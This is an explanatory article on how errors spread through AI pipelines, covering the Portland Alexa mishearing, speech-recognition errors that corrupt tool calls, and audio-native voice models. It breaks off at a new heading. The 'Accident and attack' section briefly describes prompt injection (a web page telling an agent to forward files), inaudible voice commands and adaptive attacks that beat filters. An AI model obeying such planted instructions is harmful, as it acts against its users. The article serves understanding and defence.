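# Error propagation and attacks at the interfaces between components of AI pipelines

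## How AI pipelines are built and what passes between their parts

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which the output of one component is the input of the next. In a voice assistant, one component turns sound into words, another identifies the request, and software carries it out. The point where one component passes data to another is called an interface, or boundary. The term also covers the form the data takes there, such as a line of text or a list of objects. Error propagation occurs when a mistake crosses an interface and later components treat it as correct and build on it. A signal that someone planted deliberately can spread the same way.

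The accidental version happened to a family near Portland, Oregon, in 2018. One of their Amazon Echos, loudspeakers with a built-in voice assistant called Alexa, recorded a private conversation and sent it to a man in Seattle who worked for the husband. The employee phoned and told the couple to unplug the devices. The local television station KIRO 7 broke the story. KPBS (2018) reported that the couple had Echos in every room, controlling the heating, lights and security, and were shocked when he sent them the sound file. Amazon explained what had happened in a short statement, printed in full in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation* (Pullen, 2018). The statement describes four separate mishearings.

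| Sound in the room | What the system took it for | What the Echo did next |
|---|---|---|
| A word resembling "Alexa" | The wake word, which marks the start of a command | Began treating the talk that followed as a command |
| Background conversation | A "send message" request | Asked aloud, "To whom?" |
| Background conversation | A name in the customer's contact list | Asked aloud whether that name was right |
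| Background conversation | The word "right" | Sent the recording to the contact |

This account comes from Amazon, which called the string of events unlikely, but the four errors were not independent. Once the device had mistaken a stray word for its wake word, it treated whatever came next as a reply, although nobody was talking to it. Even the confirmation question failed, because the answer came through the same microphone and recogniser as the original mistake.

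### Three pipelines

The Echo's pipeline turns speech into text, then text into action. Its first stage is speech recognition (ASR). *Revisiting the Boundary between ASR and NLU* (Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür, 2022) describes the traditional second stage, language understanding (NLU), which converts the transcript into a label for what the user wants, plus the details needed to do it. Newer systems use a large language model for the second stage. A voice agent that transcribes speech first and gives only the text to a language model is called a cascaded voice agent.

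The usual measure of the first stage is the word error rate, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. In an example from Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür, a user said "stair light on" and a Google recogniser returned "sterilite on". That is one substitution and one deletion against three spoken words, so the word error rate is two thirds.

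The tool call, at the far end, is a structured request from a model to run an outside function. It consists of a tool name and arguments, which are values passed to the tool, such as an amount, a date or a recipient. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris and the model calls a tool named "get_weather" with "Paris" as the location. Developers can force the call to fit a fixed template, and OpenAI recommends that they always do. The template guarantees only the form of the call. If the user said "Perris", a town in California, and the transcript has "Paris", the call will fit the template but contain the wrong location.

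Some voice agents use an audio-native model, which takes sound directly instead of a transcript. This removes one boundary between components, but the boundary between the model and its tools remains. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes both this design and the cascade, which includes a transcript, along with a third in which a live voice model handles the conversation and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. The guide recommends the cascade to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages, for instance to run a policy check before the agent answers.

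Vehicles and robots often use a pipeline of the same shape to process images. A camera produces frames, and a detector turns each frame into a list of objects, typically giving each a label ("pedestrian"), a box marking its place in the image and a confidence score. Other software usually links detections across frames to estimate where each object is heading, and a planner chooses a path. In this modular design, the planner receives the list but not the image, so it can't plan around a pedestrian the detector leaves off the list. Some newer driving systems use one network trained to turn camera images into a driving path, much as audio-native models process speech without a transcript.

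The remaining pipeline is a loop, from tool result to model to next tool. OpenAI's guide breaks it into five steps:

1. An application sends the model a request, together with a list of tools the model may call.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the code, using the arguments in the call.
4. The application sends the tool's output back to the model.
5. The model returns a final answer, or more tool calls, in which case the loop goes round again.

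The model calls a tool by producing text that names it, and software outside the model acts on that text. The result is typically also a string of text, in whatever format the developer chooses, which the model then interprets.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in memory linking one call to the next. To keep track of a shopping basket, for example, a shop's tool returns an identifier that the model has to copy into the arguments of later calls. If the model copies a wrong value, that value reaches every later step that uses it. Unlike a voice pipeline, which starts with sound, the loop between model and tools can take in anything a tool can fetch, including web pages, files and e-mails written by strangers.

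### How an interface fails

An interface can drop information that the next component needs. A speech recogniser typically scores many candidate transcripts, but in the classic arrangement it passes on only the highest-scoring one. Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür point out that the language-understanding component then has no access to the recogniser's uncertainty. It receives "sterilite on", for example, with no indication of whether another transcript scored nearly as high.

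By default, current speech recognition products return text with little information about how uncertain it is. According to Google Cloud's *RecognitionConfig*, the settings page for its recogniser, the service returns at most one transcript and omits word-by-word confidence, though developers can request up to 30 transcripts and turn on word confidence. OpenAI's *Transcriptions* describes a response that consists mainly of the text, with token probabilities available only on request and only from two named models. Requested confidence information may also be unreliable. Google's *Class SpeechRecognitionAlternative* warns developers that the confidence value may be inaccurate or missing.

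One remedy is to pass on a ranked list of transcripts instead of a single one. When Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür wrote, most language-understanding models accepted only a single string, so they could not use such a list. A present-day language model can take several alternatives as ordinary text, so passing only one is probably more a design habit than a technical limit. The list helps little if all its candidates are nearly the same.

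Transcription also loses tone and timing. "No… don't stop" and "no don't… stop" have opposite meanings and differ only in where the speaker pauses. A recogniser that writes "no don't stop" for both has a word error rate of zero. Google's recogniser can add punctuation, which might preserve the pause as a comma, but that setting is off by default.

A later component can also fail to pass useful information back to an earlier one. Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür describe a user who, asked to choose between 5 and 7, says "oh", hesitates, and then says "7". The speech recogniser may take the silence for the end of the answer and pass on only "oh". The dialogue manager had a record that the answer should contain a number, but did not send it to the recogniser, which could have used it to wait a little longer.

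A different failure occurs when two components interpret the same data differently, even though it arrives complete. Google's confidence value, for example, runs from 0.0 to 1.0, and higher means more likely correct, but the service also returns 0.0 when it has set no confidence. A programmer who overlooks that convention will write software that treats "no estimate" as "almost certainly wrong". Spoken punctuation creates a similar mismatch because, depending on a setting, the words "question mark" come out either as those two words or as the symbol.

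Tool names have the same weakness. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's name should be unique within one server, the program that offers a set of tools, but two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The standard advises developers to distinguish such tools with a prefix, but warns against relying on the server's name for it, because that may not be unique either. Without a way to distinguish the tools, the model can request one and the software that runs the call can run the other. A person who approves an action can also interpret the same content differently from the model that proposed it.

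The third failure is that data arrives without any mark of who sent it and with what authority. It lacks provenance, a record of where it came from and what has influenced it. A plain transcript has no such record, so "Unlock the door" is the same string whether the owner, a visitor or an actor on television said it. OpenAI's transcription service can attach speaker labels in a separate format, but these are just letters such as A and B unless the developer has supplied known speakers.

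*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in voice agents, defines a security failure formally. The system estimates a source ŝ and an intended addressee d̂ from a sound x in a context c. A policy P then gives the decision â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c), which is 1 if the operation u is permitted and 0 if it is refused. The right decision, a* = P(s*, d*, u, c), applies the same policy to the true source and addressee. Security fails when the system permits an operation it should have refused (â = 1 and a* = 0).

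The formula separates cases that are easy to confuse. In an impersonation, the estimate of the source is wrong. In Portland, that estimate may well have been right, since the speakers lived in the house and were presumably entitled to send messages from it, but the estimate of the addressee was wrong because they were talking to each other. A check that recognised their voices would probably have let the message through.

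The same question of authority arises with tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, developers should distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a server they trust. Servers that require a login should also check the caller's permission every time they receive a basket identifier, because a caller may know the identifier without having the right to use it. A system that records the provenance of its data can apply information-flow control, a set of rules enforced outside the model that govern which data may influence which actions.

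### Accident and attack

A planted signal enters through the same microphone, camera or tool result as ordinary input, and it benefits from the same missing labels and loss of information about uncertainty. One of the main varieties is the adversarial input, which somebody has altered on purpose so that a model interprets it differently from a person. Another is the inaudible voice command, a signal that people cannot hear but that a microphone turns into something speech recognition interprets as speech. A third is prompt injection, which means instructions planted in content that a model was meant to treat only as data, such as a line in a web page telling an agent to forward the user's files. Defences against prompt injection have their own literature.

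An attack differs from an accidental error in who chooses the input. An error rate is an average over inputs from ordinary use. If a voice assistant acts wrongly on one command in a thousand, the errors are a small nuisance to its owner. But an attacker who has found one sound that reliably triggers the wrong action can play that sound every time. We can't tell from the error rate whether such a sound exists or how hard it is to find.

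Chains make the difference between accidents and attacks larger. If the four mishearings in Portland were independent and each had a one in a hundred chance, the whole sequence would occur once in a hundred million tries. They were surely not independent, since the same background talk fed all four. A rare sequence is also more likely to happen somewhere when many devices are in use, and Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür cite a figure of 31% of US broadband households with a digital assistant in 2019. An attacker who can play sound into the room doesn't have to rely on chance, because they can supply all four phrases.

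Attacks are still not easy to carry out. Wang and colleagues find that many published attacks on voice systems depend on access to the model, or on the particular device, room and distance, and that attacks that work in one physical setting do not work consistently in others. Even so, a low average error rate is not evidence of safety against an attacker. Similarly, a filter that stops every attack in a fixed collection may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

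### What counts as a wrong action

Any of these pipelines can get the final action wrong in four ways. The system may call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with a wrong argument, as when a message goes to the wrong contact. It may also act when nobody wanted it to, as happened in Portland, or fail to act when somebody did, which is the likely result of "sterilite on".

The distinction between choosing a tool and giving it the right arguments matters in practice. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) surveys 136 works on voice agents and examines a few systems' published results closely. One of these systems, NemotronLabs VoiceChat, scored 82.5% on choosing tools but 33.0% when the tools and every argument had to be exactly right. The first figure is an F1 score, which balances missed choices against spurious ones, so the gap is not a direct count of wrong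 arguments. It is still wide enough to make tool choice alone a poor measure of how often the system takes the right action.

Unwanted action is harder to score because the correct result is no change. Negi and colleagues describe VGBench, a test that treats silence, a tool call and a spoken reply as equal options and includes people talking to themselves or to someone else in the room. An agent can pick the right tool for the words it received and still be wrong to act on them, for instance because a bystander spoke the command. Of the two tool-using systems that Negi and colleagues examined most closely, one had no reported figure for holding back. The other rejected at best 81.2% of irrelevant calls, with no record of actions to confirm that nothing had run.

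Missed actions need to be counted separately from unwanted ones, since an agent that never did anything would have a perfect record on unwanted actions. A correct call also does not prove that the right thing happened afterwards. Only 13 of the 91 evaluations in the survey checked either the state of the outside system or a trace of the actions carried out. OpenAI advises developers testing a booking assistant to listen to the spoken confirmation and then look up which appointment was saved.

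## How a transcription error becomes a wrong tool call

Word error rate, the usual guide to how often a cascaded voice agent will act on a misheard word, is a poor one because it counts every word as equally important. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) illustrates the problem with the command "Set the temperature to 22". If a recogniser returns either "Set a temperature to 22" or "Set the temperature to 32", one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. The agent still sets the temperature to 22 after the first error, but sets it to 32 after the second.

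An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that a 9% error rate on an eleven-sentence message could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one whole sentence missing from an otherwise perfect transcript. An agent might cope with the scattered errors, but it can't act on a request that was in the missing sentence.

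Mansoor and colleagues streamed speech to eleven current recognisers in October and November 2026. When a speaker read messages aloud in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same word error rate, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, OpenAI's rate rose to 8.8% and Zoom's to 34.7%, mostly because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words. The whispering test used 16 messages from one person, but results were similar for recordings of 107 people whispering. Four of the systems, including Zoom's, left out between 7% and 31% of the words in those recordings, while six others left out under 2%.

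Some words are lost before they reach the recogniser. An app may run a voice activity detector, a small model that detects whether anyone is speaking, and discard any audio the detector classifies as silence. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, behind such a detector, its word error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%.

### What SpeechEvalX measured

Wang, Su and Xiong built a test called SpeechEvalX to find out which transcription errors change a tool call. They used 594 spoken requests, half from each of two public test sets. The right response was a single tool call for 540 of them and no call for the other 54. For each request, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model with 7 billion parameters, either the correct transcript or the output of one of three speech recognisers. The instructions, tools and scoring were the same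 each time.

Their main score, joint call accuracy, is the share of requests that the model handled exactly right:

joint call accuracy = (correct calls + correct decisions not to call) / all requests

| Transcript from | Word error rate | Joint call accuracy | Right tool | Right arguments, given the right tool | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 82.3% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
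| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% | 86.9% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 81.5% |

Given the correct text, the model handled 489 requests correctly and got 105 wrong. Given the three recognisers' transcripts, it handled only 445, 435 and 427 correctly. A better language model might have fixed the 105 errors made with the correct text, but a better recogniser would not have.

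The word error rate ranks these three recognisers correctly. To find out which errors led to wrong tool calls, Wang, Su and Xiong introduced single errors into correct transcripts. They sorted words by their role in the task: numbers, names, negations, words that indicate which action the user wants ("intent cues"), other argument values, function words such as "the", and everything else. Two people independently labelled the roles in a sample of 120 requests and agreed closely.

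For 210 of the requests, a comparable single edit could be made in every role, so the same sentence could be tested with, for example, one wrong number and then one wrong function word. The target was always the action the speaker originally wanted. An edit harmed a request if the model was right before the edit and wrong after it, and rescued a request if the model was wrong before and right after. The net loss for a role is the number of requests harmed minus the number rescued, divided by 210. For negation, that is (58 − 4) / 210, or 25.7 percentage points.

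| Word changed | Harmed | Rescued | Net loss, in points (95% interval) | Net loss with a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 (20.0 to 31.9) | 23.3 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 (16.7 to 27.6) | 19.0 |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 (12.4 to 22.4) | 15.7 |
| Intent cue | 30 | 4 | 12.4 (8.1 to 17.1) | 10.5 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 (5.7 to 13.8) | 8.6 |
| Function word | 8 | 2 | 2.9 (0.5 to 5.7) | 3.3 |
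| Anything else | 5 | 2 | 1.4 (−0.5 to 3.8) | 1.0 |

A wrong negation reduced accuracy about nine times as much as a wrong function word, although the word error rate counts both errors equally. The ranking was the same for the second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Changing the number in each request spoiled only 51 of 210 calls, which is puzzling. By definition, the call needed that number, so changing it should have spoiled most of the calls that had been right. Some calls were already wrong, and the model may have recovered some numbers from the rest of the sentence, but the paper doesn't explain the low count. The ranking is easier to trust than the exact size of the losses. The 210 requests are also unusual, since each presumably contained a number, a name and a negation, which is more than most spoken commands contain.

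The seven kinds of edit harmed 216 requests in total, and the resulting errors fell into five groups.

| What was wrong with the result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in an argument | 103 | 47.7% |
| Missing or invalid arguments | 48 | 22.2% |
| Wrong tool | 42 | 19.4% |
| Called a tool when it should not have, or the reverse | 17 | 7.9% |
| Malformed output | 6 | 2.8% |

A fixed template for the call could catch many of the missing arguments and malformed outputs, but it would let through most of the wrong values, as with "Paris" and "Perris".

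The recognisers' own errors show a similar pattern to the planted ones. The action failed in 20 of 42 transcripts with an error in a negation, 35 of 104 with an error in a number, 37 of 128 with an error in a name and 19 of 201 with an error in a function word. Many transcripts contained several errors, so these counts don't show which error caused a failure. Function words and the "anything else" group made up 437 of the 957 labels, so nearly half of the recognisers' errors were in material that seldom affects the action. Negation errors had the highest failure rate but were also the rarest, and more failures occurred in transcripts with errors in names or numbers.

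Wang, Su and Xiong also tested how well these roles predict failure. They trained simple statistical models to estimate which edits would break a call. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a harmful edit as riskier than a harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. With only surface information, such as the type of edit and the share of words changed, the score was 0.62. Adding two measures of how far the meaning had shifted raised it to 0.70, a flag for whether the edit hit an important word raised it to 0.73, and the word's exact role raised it to 0.78. Many failures still went unpredicted. The method also needs the correct transcript, so a deployed agent could not use it to catch its own errors.

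The experiments covered only synthetic English speech and requests that needed at most one tool call, and both language models were small by current standards. Wang, Su and Xiong also did not match the edits by how likely a recogniser is to make them. The losses may therefore be quite different for a current commercial agent talking to real people.

### When the word error rate is still informative

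The word error rate tracks failures when averaged over enough speech. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, converted written questions into speech in four synthetic English accents and passed Whisper's transcripts to systems that search documents for an answer. Across all combinations of accent, question set and search method, the word error rate had a linear correlation of 0.88 with the loss in answer quality. But the rate does not measure which words are wrong. On one question set, 87% to 96% of the answers that went from right to wrong involved a mistranscribed name. In one case, the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" became "Honourable Peter Vijay", and the simplest system answered with the other film in the question.

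In *Spoken Function Calling*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 everyday tools and tested models on requests for them, using transcripts from a speech recogniser with a word error rate of 13.7%. The language model Qwen3-32B handled 64.0% of turns correctly from the written text and 49.0% from the transcripts. With transcripts, it picked the right tool almost as often (92.7%, down from 93.0%), but its score for argument values fell from 84.4 to 76.0. Peng and colleagues identify misheard proper nouns and numbers as the main bottleneck.

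*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses using a newer recogniser, GPT-4o-Transcribe, and clearer synthetic speech. Replacing text with transcripts lowered the score of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live by 1.7 points (73.0 to 71.3), Qwen3-Omni by 3.3 points and GPT-Realtime-1.5 by 5.2 points. The scoring was also more lenient, because it judged text arguments by meaning rather than exact wording. The paper treats synthetic speech as an optimistic stand-in for real calls, but its results suggest that using a good recogniser on clear speech now lowers an agent's score by only a few points. Making the written requests vaguer had a much larger effect, lowering scores by between 15 and 25 points for the two models whose results the paper describes in detail.

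Accuracy on important words is probably a better guide to choosing a recogniser than overall accuracy. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of complete voice agents, found a correlation of 0.93 between how accurately a cascade transcribed key names and codes and how often it completed the task. This doesn't prove that transcription errors caused the failures, because a cascade with a good recogniser may also have other good components.

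The share of errors that fall on important words also depends on the topic. In the meeting transcripts that *OSynth* (2026) examined, names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of the errors. The comparable share in SpeechEvalX was much lower, perhaps because ordinary commands contain less jargon. A recogniser with the same word error rate in both settings could therefore cause more trouble in the meetings. In one meeting passage, the recogniser recovered "BLE" and "ARCBUS" only once it had a list of the workplace's jargon.

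### Which tasks tolerate errors

Some uses of a transcript tolerate transcription errors much better than a tool call does. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, compared three: summarising meetings, answering questions about interviews and court cases, and labelling each remark in a meeting as a question, a statement and so on. They turned written transcripts into synthetic speech, added echo and increasing amounts of office noise, and had a small version of Whisper transcribe the result. Including the correct text, this gave them seven levels of transcription noise, with word error rates from 0 to about 90%. Four language models then did the tasks at each level.

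A model's "noise-toleration point" is the lowest word error rate at which its score falls significantly below its score on the correct text. For summaries, this was between 7% and 30%, depending on the model. A model can often still write a usable summary when one word in five of the transcript is wrong, since meetings are repetitive and a summary leaves out most of the words anyway.

Question answering was more fragile, especially under strict scoring. GPT-4o-mini tolerated a word error rate of about 21% when near matches earned partial credit, but only 4% when the answer had to match exactly. Llama 3.1 tolerated only 3% under exact matching. Exact matching is closer to what a tool call requires, because a flight number with one wrong digit is useless. The high toleration points on the labelling task, 44% and above, reflect the models' poor performance even without noise, which left little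 room for scores to fall.

Shapira and colleagues also repaired the transcripts selectively, using the correct text as a guide. Each of their seven cleaning methods fixed a different set of words: nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, all four of these together, all the remaining words, or names. Relative to the amount of correction needed, repairing names improved question answering the most for all four models, and summarising the most for three of them. For GPT-4o-mini, repairing verbs or adverbs did little for either task.

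Verbs add little when labelling remarks, but in voice commands the verb often determines which tool to call. In SpeechEvalX, errors in intent cues lowered scores by 12.4 points. Function words are useful for labelling remarks, although errors in them do almost no harm to tool calls. Any weighting of words by importance therefore has to suit the task.

The repairs also showed directly that the word error rate doesn't measure how much each error matters. When Shapira and colleagues fixed the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in transcripts with a word error rate of 90%, the rate dropped to 40%. GPT-4o-mini wrote much better summaries from these than from unrepaired transcripts that also had a rate of 40%, at least as judged by a second copy of the same model.

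### Do stronger language models cope better?

In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) tested whether a more capable language model can work out what a speaker meant despite transcription errors. They converted 1,500 Korean questions to synthetic speech, mixed in noise at seven levels and transcribed the result with Whisper. Four language models then answered from the transcripts, each with a correct written passage to consult. The scores below measure how much an answer overlaps with the right one, from 0 to 1.

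| Language model | Correct question | Moderate noise (7% of characters wrong) | Heaviest noise (50% of characters wrong) | Share of score kept in heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.663 | 0.636 | 0.469 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 0.795 | 0.518 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.824 | 0.580 | 68% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.870 | 0.839 | 0.586 | 67% |

The better models gave better answers at every noise level, but they lost about the same share of their scores as the others. SOLAR, the weakest of the four, kept the largest share. Jung and Choi conclude that the main bottleneck is information lost in transcription, which a stronger language model can do little to restore. An audio-native model built on a similar language model did somewhat better than the cascade at every noise level.

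Peng and colleagues' results for tool calls show the same pattern over a much wider range of ability. Each model lost roughly a quarter of its correct calls. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20.9% to 15.9%, Qwen3-8B from 62.8% to 47.3% and Qwen3-32B from 64.0% to 49.0%. The three models in Laskar and colleagues' test fit this pattern less well, since the best of them also lost the least, but that test had only 313 examples.

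Extra processing after transcription can increase the loss. The most complex search method in Bao's study, which links names in a graph and rewrites its query step by step, scored highest on clean text. But the gap between its scores on clean text and on Nigerian-accented speech was 36% to 67% larger than the simplest method's. Changing one letter of the film title, from "Patal" to "Patil", worsened the answers of both methods that rewrote their queries, while the methods that searched only once still answered correctly.

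In Korean, getting one character wrong can change what a question means, because each written character is a syllable and a single syllable often carries its own meaning. In one example, a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar became one about the calendar of "the first dynasty". Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts that differed from the correct question by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B gave an exactly right answer to 53% of these, and to 73% of the full set of correct questions. The two groups contain different mixes of questions, so the gap is only a rough measure of the harm. Jung and Choi left out all questions containing digits, so their results don't cover misheard numbers.

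When the models were told that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors, the scores of the two largest models changed by at most 0.006, and SOLAR did noticeably worse. A general warning doesn't help much because it doesn't identify which word is wrong.

### Why plausible mistakes get through

Language models can correct many errors when the transcript is obviously bad. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, asked GPT-4o-mini to correct transcripts from several recognisers. On speeches from political proceedings, it cut the smallest Whisper model's word error rate from 44.1% to 21.5%. But on clearly read audiobooks, it raised another recogniser's rate from 2.8% to 4.3%.

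Pulikodan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer the same questions from the correct text and from each transcript, and counted how often the answers differed in meaning. On the political speeches, replacing the smallest Whisper model with the largest cut the word error rate from 44.1% to 19.0%, but the share of differing answers fell only from 47.2% to 43.5%. They suggest the share fell so little because recognisers of all sizes get the same rare words wrong, and language models often fail to restore them. Some of the differences may come from the method, since language models also wrote the questions and judged the answers.

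Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separated the good that a corrector does from the harm. With each term expressed as a share of the words spoken, the improvement in word error rate is:

improvement = words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed

A model that corrects transcripts can introduce about as many errors as it fixes, leaving the word error rate almost unchanged. When Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected another recogniser's transcripts of English medical dictation without access to the audio, the word error rate rose by only 0.05 points. But the model had repaired about 2% of the words and introduced errors into 13.8% of the transcripts that were previously perfect.

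When Gemini corrected its own drafts on three sets of recordings, it broke between 13% and 32% of those that were already right. With the sound available as well, it broke only 1% to 3%. The instructions differed between the two conditions, so the sound may not explain the whole difference, and some of the "errors" were only matters of spelling. A second model, Voxtral, rarely changed anything and did not show the same pattern. The examples from medical dictation are still instructive:

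| What the speaker said | Transcript | After correction from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| forxiga (a diabetes drug) | forxa | forxiga |
| loss of hair | loss of hair | loss of hearing |
| seizure | see you soon | see you soon |
| oxiconazole (an antifungal) | oxyconosol | oxycontin (an opioid painkiller) |

"Forxa" is recognizably an error because it is not a word, and only one common drug name is close to it. "Oxyconosol" is also visibly wrong, but the model replaced it with "oxycontin", a different and more familiar drug. The word error rate stayed the same because one wrong word replaced another, but a misspelling that a pharmacist might have queried had become the name of a real and dangerous drug. "See you soon" is an ordinary phrase, so nothing in it suggests a medical emergency, and the instructions in that test also discouraged the large change needed to correct it.

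Probability theory explains why the plausible errors are the hard ones. Let *w* be the words the speaker might have said and *t* the transcript. By Bayes' rule,

P(*w* | *t*) ∝ P(*t* | *w*) × P(*w*)

The best guess at what the speaker said depends on how easily those words could have produced this transcript and how likely anyone was to say them. If the transcript has "Sterilite on", "stair light on" sounds similar and is a much more likely command, which can justify a correction. But if the speaker said 22 and the transcript has 23, a sensible model will keep the error, because both are ordinary temperatures and 23 matches the transcript better.

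Context can sometimes expose a transcription error. A thermostat agent with a record of the owner's usual settings might flag 32 degrees but would still accept a mistaken 23. A model that tried to correct every ordinary number would start to introduce errors into correct transcripts, as Gemini did with "loss of hair". Any further evidence has to come from outside the text, such as the recogniser's confidence in that word or the speaker's answer to "Did you say 23?"

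## Whether models that take sound directly avoid these errors

An audio-native model still has the original sound when it chooses an action, and that sound holds some of the evidence that a transcript lacks. The model can in principle use the pause that separates "No… don't stop" from "no don't… stop", or detect that a speaker hesitated over a number. OpenAI gives the loss of tone and pacing as one reason for moving its voice products away from transcription, which also slowed replies.

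An audio-native model can also keep more than one reading of a word open. A basic cascade settles on the likeliest transcript first and then chooses an action from that alone. Leaving tone aside, a model that has the sound *x* and the earlier conversation *c* could weigh every possible wording *w*:

P(action | *x*, *c*) = Σ P(action | *w*, *c*) × P(*w* | *x*, *c*), summed over all *w*

Suppose a place name sounds slightly more like "Paris" than "Perris", by 55 to 45. A cascade that passes on only the best transcript will pass on "Paris". But if the caller has just asked about traffic in southern California, and that makes the Californian town four times as likely a topic as the French capital, the odds become 180 to 55 in favour of Perris, or about 77%. A model that takes sound directly could combine the sound and the context in this way, but so could a cascade whose recogniser passed on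 both names with their scores. A trained model at best approximates this calculation, and it may not use the sound even though it receives it.

Developers lose a place to check for errors when a model takes sound directly. In a cascade, they can compare the transcript with the recording to see whether the recogniser or the language model made the mistake. The survey *From Auditory Intelligence to Auditory Agency* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes less visible decisions as a drawback of keeping the sound, particularly when the same model also plans and calls tools. A developer can run a separate recogniser alongside the agent, but its transcript may not match what the agent recognised. The log will still show that the agent looked up Paris, but not whether it misrecognised the name or recognised it correctly and reasoned badly. A text filter also has no text to examine when an attacker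 hides instructions in the sound.

### Answering questions in noise

In the Korean study described earlier, Jung and Choi compared a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio-native model. The comparison is fairly close because both systems are built around the same language model. The scores again measure overlap with the right answer.

| Characters Whisper got wrong | Cascade | Audio-native model | Difference |
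|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (no added noise) | 0.813 | 0.850 | 0.037 |
| 7% | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.045 |
| 11% | 0.761 | 0.814 | 0.053 |
| 26% | 0.666 | 0.735 | 0.069 |
| 50% (heaviest noise) | 0.518 | 0.630 | 0.112 |

Only part of that lead comes from avoiding the transcript. The cascade's language model scored 0.819 when given the correct written questions, so perfect transcription would have raised the cascade's score on clean speech by only 0.006. The audio-native model was 0.037 ahead on clean speech, presumably because its further training had also made it better at answering the questions. The drop in scores between clean speech and the heaviest noise is more informative, with the cascade losing 36% of its score and the audio-native model losing 26%.

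Jung and Choi also show cases in which one wrong character made the cascade fail while the audio-native model answered correctly. They call the comparison preliminary because it covers only one audio-native model. It also covers only one recogniser, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

### Calling tools from sound

For tool calls, taking sound directly gives almost no advantage. Laskar and colleagues also gave their three models the 313 requests as sound, without a transcript. They compared each model with itself, so differences in reasoning ability between models don't confound the result.

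| Model | Correct text | Sound | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Two models scored higher with sound than with the transcript and the third scored lower, but the difference was never more than 1.5 points. The synthetic voice mattered more. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored from 54.0 to 64.0 depending on which of six voices read the requests. Laskar and colleagues advise companies to choose an audio-native model only if it improves accuracy, speed and cost in their own setting, and otherwise to treat the cascade as the safer choice.

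They also collected the cases where a model made exactly the right call from text but the wrong one from sound, and sorted them by type of error.

| What went wrong | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live (229 cases) | GPT-Realtime-1.5 (254) | Qwen3-Omni (329) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision about using a tool at all | 25.8% | 37.4% | 30.4% |
| Choice of tool | 11.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Missing, invalid or misplaced arguments | 5.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% |
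| Wrong value in an argument | 57.2% | 54.3% | 39.5% |

Wrong values are the largest group for every model, as they were for the cascades in SpeechEvalX. So a model without a transcript still mishears names and numbers, and these mistakes still end up as wrong values. More surprisingly, the first row shows that the model made the wrong decision about whether to use a tool in a quarter to more than a third of the cases, which suggests that better hearing alone wouldn't close the gap.

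Some of these failures may have had little to do with sound, though. Gemini's 229 cases are about 12% of its 1,878 spoken requests, but its average score fell by only 2.6 points. Partial credit explains some of the difference, but the model probably also got some requests right from sound that it had got wrong from text. Laskar and colleagues allowed some randomness in the models' output where the settings permitted it, so rerunning the same text would also have produced a few new errors.

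On a separate set of 300 spoken requests, some of which needed no tool, the models called tools too often. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 92.7% of the requests that needed a tool call but only 43.9% of those that didn't. The figures for GPT-Realtime-1.5 were 85.2% and 73.1%.

### Whole conversations

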